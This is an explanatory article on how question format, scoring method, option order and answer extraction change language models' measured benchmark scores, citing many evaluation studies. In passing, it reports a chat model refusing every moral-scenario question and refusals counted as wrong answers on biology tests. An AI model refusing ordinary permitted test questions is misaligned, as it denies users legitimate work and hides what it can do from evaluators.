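# Generating an answer and choosing one: how question format changes what language models appear able to do

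## Choosing an answer and writing one

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests because a computer can mark those instantly. But people who use the models rarely supply options to choose from. They ask a question and read the model's answer. The same model can do well at choosing an answer and badly at writing one, or the reverse, even when the questions are the same.

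Both tasks draw on the same kind of probabilities. To produce text, the software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to what is already there, computes new probabilities for the token after it, and carries on until the answer ends. A choice can come about in two ways. The model can write it, say as the letter B. Or the tester can skip the writing, look up how probable the model makes each option, and count the highest as its choice. For an option several tokens long, the tester multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it or, equivalently, adds the logarithms:

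log P(answer | question) = sum over all tokens of log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, starts from this sum when scoring models whose weights are public. Closed models have to write their choice because outsiders cannot see the probabilities.

An invented example shows how the same probabilities can produce a wrong written answer and a correct choice. South Africa's three capitals are Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein. Johannesburg, its largest city, is not a capital. Suppose a model, asked to name a capital of South Africa, gives Johannesburg a probability of 0.40, Pretoria 0.35, Bloemfontein 0.05 and Durban 0.02. If it writes the most probable answer, it will wrongly write Johannesburg. If a tester compares only Bloemfontein, Durban and two even less probable cities,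 the model will correctly choose Bloemfontein. A little more training might raise Pretoria to 0.45, which would make the written answer correct. But if the tester then lists Johannesburg with Bloemfontein and leaves out Pretoria, the model will choose wrongly, because Bloemfontein is still at 0.05 and the list now includes a more probable wrong answer.

### One question in five formats

The South African question can go to a model in at least five forms.

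| Format | What the model receives | What earns the mark | Odds for a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open generation | "Name a capital of South Africa." | Writing any of the three capitals | Close to zero |
| Single-select multiple choice | The question, with Durban, Bloemfontein, Kimberley and Johannesburg as options A to D | Answering B | 1 in 4 |
| Multiple-response | "Which of these are capitals of South Africa?", with Pretoria, Durban, Cape Town, Johannesburg and Bloemfontein | Selecting all three capitals and neither of the others | 1 in 32 |
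| Verification | "Is Bloemfontein a capital of South Africa?" | Answering yes | 1 in 2 |
| Option scoring | The question, with or without the list; the model writes nothing | Giving Bloemfontein the highest probability of the four options | 1 in 4 |

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between the top row and the rest. In open generation, the model receives a question and writes a response, and the grader must decide whether that response is one of the correct answers. In multiple choice, the model also receives a correct answer and several distractors (wrong options), so it only has to tell the correct answer from the distractors. Tasks of this second kind, including choosing, ranking and judging, are called discrimination.

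Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. If a question asks for a capital of South Africa, "Pretoria" and "Pretoria, where the government sits" are both right, but a program that looks for one exact string will mark the second wrong. Chandak and colleagues favour answer matching, in which another language model compares the written answer with a reference answer. For a question like this, the reference needs to list every capital, because "Bloemfontein" would be wrongly marked incorrect if the reference named only Pretoria. In their comparison with human graders, they kept only questions with a single correct answer.

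Verification looks like the easiest format, and a single yes/no question is a weak test because a model that agrees with everything will pass it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore ask each question twice, once with the true answer and once with a false one, and average the two success rates, so a model that always agrees scores 50%. They point out that the choice of false answer matters, since a model will reject "banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". They also suggest that verifying might be easier than writing because a verdict is a choice among a handful of tokens, while a written answer is a sequence drawn from the full vocabulary, with a chance of error at each step. Chandak and colleagues use a stricter rule, showing the model each option separately and giving credit only if it accepts the right one and rejects every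 distractor. With four options, guessing yes or no at random would succeed once in 16 tries.

Option scoring covers several methods. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared test on Arabic and Islamic culture, lists the options and compares only the probabilities of their letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares this method with two alternatives. One scores the full text of each answer without showing the model the others, and the other is a hybrid that lists the answers without letters and scores their full text. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) includes a version without distractors, which records the probability of the right answer and so gives no count of correct answers. These methods may disagree with one another, or with what the model would have written.

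### What guessing earns

Some of the advantage of having options is plain luck, and simple algebra gives a first estimate of how much. Suppose a model knows a share c of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its expected score p is

p = c + (1 − c)/k

and solving for c gives the usual chance correction:

c = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

The format gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same questions with and without options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest among four options should score 50 + 12.5 = 62.5%. If it writes the right answer to 50% of the questions and picks the right option on 62.5%, guessing accounts for the whole gap. If it picks the right option on 75%, its score corrected for guessing is 66.7%, and 12.5 points of the 25-point raw gap need another explanation.

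Quite different explanations fit that 75% exactly, so the score alone is not enough to identify the right one. On the questions it cannot answer in writing, the model might rule out two distractors every time and guess between the remaining two options. It might instead recognise the right answer to a third of those questions and guess at random on the rest. Or the options might contain a choice-only shortcut, a pattern that reveals the answer without the question.

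School examiners have long known about this problem. Their version of the correction, as Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. If nobody leaves a question blank, this is the same formula in marks instead of percentages. Frary gives the example of a candidate who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one distractor on each. This candidate should get 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ marks, where the know-or-guess account predicts zero. For this reason, Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer and warns against reading a corrected score as what the person would have got on a fill-in-the-blank test. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and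 Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

The correction is still useful for comparing scores across formats with different odds of a correct guess. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests what models can tell about the numerical precision they run at, uses it because some of its questions have three options and others have two. A raw score of 60% becomes 40% after correction with three options and 20% with two.

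Luck does not always fully explain why models score higher when they are given options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same 670 problems, first with four options and then with the answer left for them to compute. Scores were 30 to 45 points higher with options. Corrections, including one for chance, reduced the gap to 20 to 39 points, and also removing items with faulty answer keys reduced it to between 12 and 27. For the weakest models these figures are upper bounds, because some of their difficulty was with the computing format itself.

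Multiple-response questions are much harder to guess correctly than single-select ones. Five statements that are independently true or false allow 32 (2⁵) patterns of answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, against 20% for single-select with five options. A model that knew the answers to half the questions and guessed the rest would score 51.6% on multiple-response questions, compared with 60% on single-select. Guessing gets easier as partial knowledge grows, since a model sure of three statements has a 1 in 4 chance on the remaining two. It also gets easier if the question states how many options are correct. If three out of five are correct, there are only ten possible selections.

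### Which questions, not just how many

Averages also don't show whether a model gets the same questions right in both formats. When each question has a result in both, there are four cases: the model is right both times, wrong both times, right only when given options, or right only when it writes its own answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, sorts the results of five closed models this way. Because written answers could earn partial credit, it counts only clear passes and clear failures and leaves out those in between, about 39% of cases. The rest divided as follows, in percent of all cases.

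| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option chosen** | 21 | 19 |
| **Wrong option chosen** | 6 | 15 |

Written answers clearly failed in 34% of cases. In 19% of all cases, the written answer failed but the model picked the right answer from four options. Blind guessing would have produced 8 or 9%. For example, when asked when a customer's testimonial begins, all five models picked 08:12 from a list of four times, but none of them wrote it unaided. The reverse also happened, but less often. Asked to sum up another recording, all five models wrote the right answer, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong answer from the list.

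Medical educators call the two mixed cells positive cueing, when a student gets only the multiple-choice version right, and negative cueing, when only the written answer is right. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, studied students who wrote first and chose afterwards. The median rate of positive cueing was about 20% of questions in each of two courses, and the median rate of negative cueing was about 4%. These rates are fairly close to the audio models', though both sets of figures include some lucky guesses.

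If a model scores 50 out of 100 both when it writes its own answers and when it is given options, the format gap is zero, whether it got the same 50 questions right each time or the opposite 50. Chandak and colleagues found a less extreme case when they tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Its accuracy was about 50% by verification and about 52% by answer matching. They then compared each method, question by question, with rule-based marking of the written answers, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Answer matching scored 0.97 and verification scored 0.43. With accuracies this close to half, a score of 0.43 means that verification and rule-based marking disagreed on roughly 28 questions in 100.

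Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing something from memory, from recognition, which is identifying it when it appears. Coane and Umanath (2021), in *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, put 421 questions to older Americans, some of whom wrote their answers while others chose among four options. The writers got 33% right and the choosers 59%, or 45% after correction for chance. On the hardest quarter of the questions, they scored 3% and 29%, so choosing added little beyond luck. On the next quarter, they scored 18% and 51%, or 35% after correction. Knowledge of this sort is available in memory but not accessible without a cue. Recognition is not always easier, however. People did better without options on 23 of the questions, and *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* describes "recognition failure", in which people miss a word they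 have stored because the context in which they learned it is absent. A lower written score also need not mean that the test measures something else. Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, found open questions clearly harder, but the people who did well in one format did well in the other, and a single underlying ability fitted the results. Nor are written scores always lower. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups of students and found significantly lower written scores only after removing one group that scored much higher in writing.

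Whether any of this carries over to language models has to be tested by experiment, and the research addresses three questions. The first is what causes the gap: luck, clues in the options, the way testers read off a choice, or facts that a model has stored but cannot produce. The second is which score better indicates what a model can do, including its latent capability, meaning what it could do if prompted or trained to show its best. The third is what the gap implies for safety testing, where developers and governments want to know whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it behaves well. The evidence on this third question is mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites one study that found a substantial gap between multiple-choice and open versions of the same safety questions, and another in which multiple-choice safety scores correlated with the safety of what the models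 wrote.

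## How a choice is scored

A tester can read a model's choice from the probabilities of the letters A to D, from the probabilities of the options' full texts, or from what the model writes. A gap between question formats that appears with one method may shrink, disappear or reverse with another.

### Three readings of one question

When asked to name a capital of South Africa, the invented model from the earlier example gave Johannesburg a probability of 0.40 and Bloemfontein 0.05. The tester now offers it four cities as options A to D. The numbers below are also invented.

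| Option | Letter as first token of the reply | Full name, without the list | Tokens in the name | Average log probability per token | Letter after a few words of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Durban | **0.11** | 0.020 | 1 | −3.91 | 0.10 |
| B. Bloemfontein | 0.08 | 0.050 | 4 | **−0.75** | **0.70** |
| C. Kimberley | 0.02 | 0.001 | 2 | −3.45 | 0.05 |
| D. Johannesburg | 0.05 | **0.400** | 1 | −0.92 | 0.15 |

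The letter reading selects Durban, option A. This model tends to answer in sentences, so it assigns a probability of 0.70 to "The" as its first token and only 0.26 to the four letters combined. The tester ignores "The" and takes the most probable letter.

Under the full-text reading, the choice is Johannesburg if the tester uses the plain probability of each name. Plain probability puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Many testers therefore divide the log probability by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. This changes the choice to Bloemfontein, but the change doesn't come from knowledge of capitals. Once the first token of "Bloemfontein" is given, the other three are nearly certain, and they raise the average. The same averaging puts Kimberley ahead of Durban, although Kimberley's plain probability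 is 20 times lower.

If the tester lets the model write its answer, the model begins "The capital on this list is" and continues with B, Bloemfontein. So the letter reading gives Durban, the plain full text gives Johannesburg, and the written reply gives Bloemfontein.

### One answer, several wordings

Probabilities add up to one, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". When asked for the most populous country in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 ranked "USA"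 above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

Their remedy compares each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:".

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | lead-in)

A rare phrase is also improbable after the lead-in, so dividing by that probability cancels much of the penalty for rarity. The largest GPT-3 model's percentage of correct answers varied greatly with the scoring method.

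| Benchmark | Plain probability | Average per token | Divided by lead-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | **66.7** |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |

No method won everywhere, and on two of the four benchmarks the range was over 20 points.

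*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when competition between wordings can change a choice. If the probability left over from the listed options is smaller than the leading option's margin over the runner-up, competition cannot have changed the result. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10, so "puddle" could reach at most 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

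In the South African example, Johannesburg is a real mistake by the model, because other wordings of Bloemfontein could not make up Johannesburg's lead of 0.35. The listed names total 0.471, which leaves 0.529. Pretoria, which is not another name for Bloemfontein, accounts for 0.35 of that remainder, so at most 0.179 could belong to other wordings.

Surface form competition nearly disappears when the prompt includes a lettered list of answers, since the model only has to produce a letter. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave six models such a list and one worked example, all six put almost all their probability on the listed letters. Accuracy did not always rise as well, and two models with no training in following instructions did best when they saw only the question. For the two strongest models, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after the lead-in alone generally lowered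 accuracy. Surface form competition is now mainly a concern for testers who score the full text of each answer without showing the model the list.

### Favourite letters

Models can also be biased toward particular answer letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved all the right answers to the same letter. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the right answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

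A model might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. To distinguish these biases, Zheng and colleagues scrambled the letters in one test, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and removed them in another. They measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Most of the bias therefore came from the letters. Some models also favoured certain positions, but with no regular pattern.

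Their correction, PriDe, treats each letter's probability as a product of two factors:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

The tester estimates the model's preference for each letter by rotating the options on about 5% of the questions, then divides the scores on the remaining questions by that preference. If the invented model preferred A twice as strongly as any other letter, Durban's 0.11 would fall to 0.055 and Bloemfontein would have the highest score, 0.08.

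Open-weight models still show this bias, as Ok, Park and Lee found in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026). They tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and rotated the options so that each appeared once at every letter. If a model sticks with the same option throughout, it picks each letter once. Only questions on which its choice flips can make the totals uneven, which gives an exact identity:

unevenness over all questions = share of questions that flip × unevenness over those that flip

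Both kinds of unevenness are standard deviations of the letters' shares. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a mild preference (0.05) gets the same total, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a strong preference (0.20).

More accurate models flipped their answers much less often (rank correlation −0.95). High accuracy also limits how many questions can flip, because each one that does produces at least one wrong answer during the rotation. With four options and 95% average accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. Correcting for letter preference barely reduced flips. Asking each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then combining the probabilities, removed about a third of the flips, partly because models settled on the same wrong option.

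The same limit helps explain why the bias hardly matters for strong models on tests where they score close to 100%. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave the American law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Shuffling the five options had no meaningful effect on accuracy. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 1,037 questions, and a model that averaged 98.8% over all rotations of the options could flip on at most 6% of the questions.

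High accuracy does not protect against position bias on questions without a right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five actions, listed in random order, in crisis scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose A 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The difference is small, but far too large to be due to chance over 29,580 answers.

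Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a model towards a letter. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote questions and options out of random words and picked a "right" answer at random, so guessing would score about 25%. When the right answer was in the same position in all five examples and the test question, some models scored above 95%. They then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. Several of the 13 models fell close to 25%, although others stayed near 50%.

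A model's score can also depend on the question's punctuation and layout. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) put questions about images to seven models in 48 equivalent layouts, using letters or numerals, dots or brackets, and commas or line breaks. They controlled for option order, but changing the layout still moved one model from second-last to first on one benchmark. Part of the cause was the way software splits text into tokens. It may turn "(A" into a single token, so the token for a plain "A", which the model has to answer with, never appears in the question. Newer models' scores still varied with layout, though less, and GPT-5.2-mini's ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%.

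### The first word of a reply

Scoring by letter assumes that a reply opens with its choice. That suited early models, which continued the text after "Answer:". Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, may open with "Sure" or decline to answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable first letter with the choice in the written reply for six such models. On MMLU, the two disagreed for 51.4% of questions with Llama2-7b-Chat and 10.2% with a Mistral model of similar size. The Llama model scored 41.0% by its written choices and 34.9% by its first letters, while the Mistral model's two scores differed by less than half a percentage point. First letters can also give the higher score. In one subject, moral scenarios, the Llama model refused every question in writing and so scored zero, but some of its first letters were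 correct.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found a larger difference for Gemma-7b, which scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written choice. Gemma usually began with the word "Answer", so the letter came at a later token. Scoring by that later token made the results slightly more stable when the options were reordered, but written choices were even more stable.

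More recent evidence also suggests that the first token is a poor guide to what a model knows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined Gemma4-31B on school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable less than one in a million. Yet when the researchers forced it to start with one of the less probable tokens, it solved almost as many problems. These problems were not multiple-choice, but the result suggests a risk for multiple-choice tests too. If the most probable first token is not a letter, the tester will be comparing the tiny probabilities given to the letters. Asking for a letter alone may avoid the problem in strong models. In Ku's tests, GPT-5 scored 98.6% when told to reply with only a letter, almost exactly its score without that instruction.

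### Choices that the marking program misses

Reading the choice a model writes solves the first-token problem, but a program must then find that choice in the reply. Most programs search for fixed patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and count anything else as missing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, on the harder ARC science questions, this search failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. Ranking those two models by score would mostly reflect how they format their answers.

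Recent safety reports describe the same problem. When scoring misses a correct answer in a test for dangerous knowledge, the model looks less capable, and so safer, than it is. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that the company's open-weight coding model and its Llama 4 Maverick sometimes wrote their choices in the wrong format on the chemistry and biology tests. Meta treated this as an artefact of the test and used a language model to extract the final answers before scoring.

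Using a language model to extract the choice from a reply is a sensible fix, but that model needs checking too. On opinion questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that simple text matching identified the choice correctly 55% of the time. A small language model given no examples did so 35% of the time, but reached 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring error caused by a dollar sign. Three multiple-response biology tests told models to finish with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "LETTERS" stood for the letters they selected. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the marking program treated their clear selections as missing. Reflection AI now removes the sign from every model's replies before marking them, but it kept the all-or-nothing scoring rule.

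When scores are close, missing a few correct answers can change the ranking. On the molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5% and the next model 47.7%. If the program had missed one in fifty of Beam's correct answers, Beam would have ranked below that model.

### Separating scoring artefacts from real gaps

A gap in scores is a scoring artefact if it comes from replies that were not read, from the method used to read the answers, or from the order of the options. Each of these causes can be tested for with a separate check.

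When a program cannot read some replies, the tester has to check why. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average because its program could not extract an answer or a confidence statement. Some contained the right content without naming an option, and some reasoning models reached the length limit before they finished. A clear choice in the wrong format should be scored like any other, and a reply that was cut off needs a longer limit. A refusal is real behaviour, but it does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. The three Beam tests above count refusals and unfinished replies as wrong answers, so we cannot distinguish them from ignorance by the score alone.

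The scoring method can determine whether answer options seem to help or hurt a model. Gemma-7b gets 50.8% of MMLU questions right when scored by its written choices and 30.2% when scored by its first tokens. Suppose it had answered 40% of the same questions correctly without options. The options would then seem to raise its accuracy by about 11 points under the first method and lower it by about 10 under the second. A conclusion that depends this much on the scoring method is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

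Shuffling the options tests for letter and position bias, but the tester should compare results on individual questions as well as totals. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options on a social-bias test in which one option was "unknown". With a single fixed order, the overall rate of choosing "unknown" was off by only 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of questions the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer because the options had moved.

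Shuffling cannot remove clues in the wording of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions, and placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Average scores stayed within 2.2 points of the scores with the original order, so position bias did not explain how the models found the right answers.

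## Why showing the options raises scores

A list of options contains information that the question does not, and a test-taker can use it in at least four ways. The simplest is elimination. Someone who has never heard of Triton can work out which planet it orbits if the options are Mercury, Venus, Mars and Neptune. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and the moons of Mars are Phobos and Deimos, which leaves Neptune.

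In mathematics, working backwards from the options is often easier than solving the problem directly. Finding a number x for which x³ + x = 130 takes some thought, but if the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, you can try each one in a short calculation and find that 5 fits.

A list of options can also turn a near miss into a correct answer. A model that multiplies 48 by 27 and writes 1,286 gets no marks. If the options are 1,026, 1,296, 1,536 and 2,096, it will probably choose 1,296, which is the closest option and the right answer.

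The fourth way is a choice-only shortcut, which lets a model pick the answer from the options without using the question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, give the example of a question that shows a picture of an actress and asks for her date of birth. The options are 15 June 1984, 5 July 1985, 5 July 1984, 7 May 1984, 25 July 1983, 5 June 1983 and 15 July 1985. The right answer, 5 July 1984, combines the most common day, month and year on the list. Patterns like this are likely whenever someone makes distractors by changing parts of the right answer.

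To see how much a list of options can raise scores, Liu and colleagues added five plausible wrong answers to each question in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that normally require written answers. The third column below shows the score each model would have received if it had chosen correctly whenever it could write the answer and guessed on the rest.

| Model | Written answers, % right | Predicted with guessing, % | Six options, % right |
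|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 19.2 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 28.3 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 53.3 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 57.5 | 77 |

The models scored 11 to 20 points above that prediction. Elimination alone could produce gains of this size. For example, Qwen3-4B would score about 35% if it could rule out three distractors on every question it couldn't answer and guessed among the remaining three options.

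### Reasoning before or after seeing the list

A model's score depends heavily on when it sees the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. To find questions that make sense both with and without options, they dropped those that contain phrases such as "which of the following" or stop in mid-sentence. This cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, from 12,032 questions to 7,130. For the comparison with written answers, they kept only questions whose answers a program could mark, such as numbers and formulas.

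They presented the questions in several arrangements, of which these four matter most.

| Arrangement | What the model has in view while it reasons |
|---|---|
| Written answer | The question |
| Options last | The question; afterwards it sees the list and names a letter at once |
| Options first | The question and the list |
| Options only | The list |

They measured "exploitation" with a formula that adjusts for guessing among k options:

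E = (score with options − 1/k) − written score × (k − 1)/k

E is the score with options minus the score that the know-or-guess account predicts. In the SimpleQA table, it is the difference between the last two columns.

Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to written scores when the options came last, but large models did much better on multiple choice than in writing when the options came first. Raman and colleagues reported an advantage of 30 to 40 points for models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Guessing among four options cannot explain a gap that large, because it adds at most 25 points, and adds that much only for a model that can't write any correct answers.

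Reasoning models benefited most. In an earlier version of the study, most of the leading open reasoning models had a larger gap, after the adjustment for guessing, than any ordinary model. That version also compared options-first scores with a more generous count, which gave a model credit for a question if it either wrote the right answer or picked the right option with options last. The three largest ordinary models still scored higher with options first, so the list helped them while they were reasoning, as well as giving them something to match their answer against.

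Most reasoning models could not take the same test because they always reason again once the list of options appears. Raman and colleagues could test the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off. With reasoning off for the final choice, the gap was wider than for the ordinary models.

Near misses account for some of the advantage, though how much depends on the model. When Gemma-3-12B wrote a wrong answer but chose the right option, that option was the one closest to its written answer 86% of the time. For a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 21%. With four options, one might expect about 25% if closeness played no part, so near misses probably explain little of the larger model's gain. Strict marking may also have contributed, because the program marked a number as incorrect if the model gave more decimal places than it needed and the extra digits were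 wrong.

The advantage is also much smaller on some tests. Liu and colleagues compared formats on MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense without their options. GPT-4.1 scored 81.0% with options and 78.7% without, and GPT-5-mini scored 87.3% and 85.9%. Guessing among ten options would explain almost all of both gaps. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0% and 61.4%, and guessing would leave nearly 6 points of that gap unexplained. A model that can already write most of the answers has little to gain from seeing the options, so the gap of 30 to 40 points does not apply to every large model.

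Showing the options also lowered some small models' scores, and Raman and colleagues warn against treating a small model's low multiple-choice score as proof that it lacks the ability. Distractors seem to be one reason for the lower scores. In the options-only arrangement, some ordinary models scored below chance because they tended to pick options with features that were more common in wrong answers. This happened mostly on benchmarks that originally had no options. For several of these, the distractors were wrong answers from other models, the sort of mistakes a small model might choose.

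Other losses are harder to attribute to distractors. With options last, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the right answer and then named a wrong option 52% of the time. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B did so 68% of the time, and Llama-3-8B less than 1% of the time. Because the rates vary so erratically between models, these losses look more like trouble with giving a one-token reply.

Harder distractors did not reliably reduce the advantage of seeing the options, and for some models they increased it. The version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model picks often doesn't show what mistake it made. If the wrong answer a model reached is not on the list, it has to pick a different one.

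### Which questions benefit

The gap between multiple-choice and written scores also varies with the kind of question. In *LongAudioSpan*, a benchmark of long recordings, the gap was widest for questions about when something happens. Without options, the five closed models kept only 53% of their multiple-choice score on these questions. They also scored poorly on counting events, but nearly as poorly with options as without. Lucky guesses should raise multiple-choice scores equally on both kinds of question, so luck cannot explain the difference. More likely, a model can check four listed times against the recording more easily than it can find the time itself.

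Choosing correctly was only a weak sign that a model could write a good answer. The models' written answers earned an average of 53.8% of the available credit on questions where they picked the right option, and 34.1% where they picked a wrong one. If we pick one case with a right choice and one with a wrong choice at random, the case with the right choice has the better written answer about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection.

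### When the right answer is missing

If a model gets its answers by elimination, it should struggle when every listed answer is wrong. Raman and colleagues tested this by replacing one option with "No other option is correct". The new option replaced the right answer in one question out of k, where k is the number of options, and a wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always chose it would do no better than chance. Most models scored 10 to 20 points lower than with the original options. The 70-billion-parameter R1 chose the new option 58% of the time when it was right and 6% of the time when it was wrong.

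Many newer models have the same weakness. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answer from the options and told eleven models that it might be missing. The best model still chose a wrong option 12% of the time, and the worst 97.5%. Seven of the eleven chose one on more than half of the questions.

However, a low score on this kind of test does not prove that a model relied on the options. Without seeing the options, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the right answer to 61.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions that Liu and colleagues used. When "none of the above" replaced the right option, it scored only 22.9%, so it failed to choose "none of the above" on many questions that it could answer unaided.

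In one example, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, saw a picture of dense trees and had to name the environment. The options were shopping mall, street, home and none of the above. The model recognised a forest but took "none of the above" to mean that the environment could not be identified, so it rejected that option and chose "home".

### Answering without the question

Hiding the question is the clearest way to look for choice-only shortcuts. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a strategy of always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama-2-70B chose the right ending for 58.5% of HellaSwag passages without seeing the passages, 33 percentage points more than that strategy. People wrote the right endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong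 ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

They then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the tests. If so, they should have remembered the right letter even when all four options were identical or blank, but they beat the simple strategy only once, and barely. The second was that some answers look right on their own, as a name like Albert Einstein might. When the models judged each option separately, they did worse on the ARC science questions and MMLU than with all the options in view, so they must also have been comparing options. For example, one even number among three odd ones stands out only when the others are visible.

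The third explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. Llama-2 had to invent a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC, the invented question had an answer among the options and led Llama-2 to the right one in 43 cases. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original.

Newer models can do this too, and how well depends on both the model and the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for would-be appeal judges. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option has "various" in place of "minor". Only the first is legal language, so anyone who knows the civil code has good reason to prefer it without reading the question. A program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation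 for the wording of each option got only 12.8% of the questions right, so copying from statutes was not enough to give the answers away.

Filtering did not remove every question that a model could answer from the options alone. The filter gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and dropped any question it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 questions left, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Of 18 models that took no part in the filtering, 14 stayed within about 3 points of chance after a correction for preferences for certain answer positions.

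The same method found nothing on LEXam, another legal benchmark, because its options read like "i and iii" and mean nothing without the question. Rewriting the distractors in the Ukrainian exam overcorrected and lowered accuracy to 16.8%. A score that far below chance also reveals a pattern, since test-takers could raise their score by avoiding whatever looks right.

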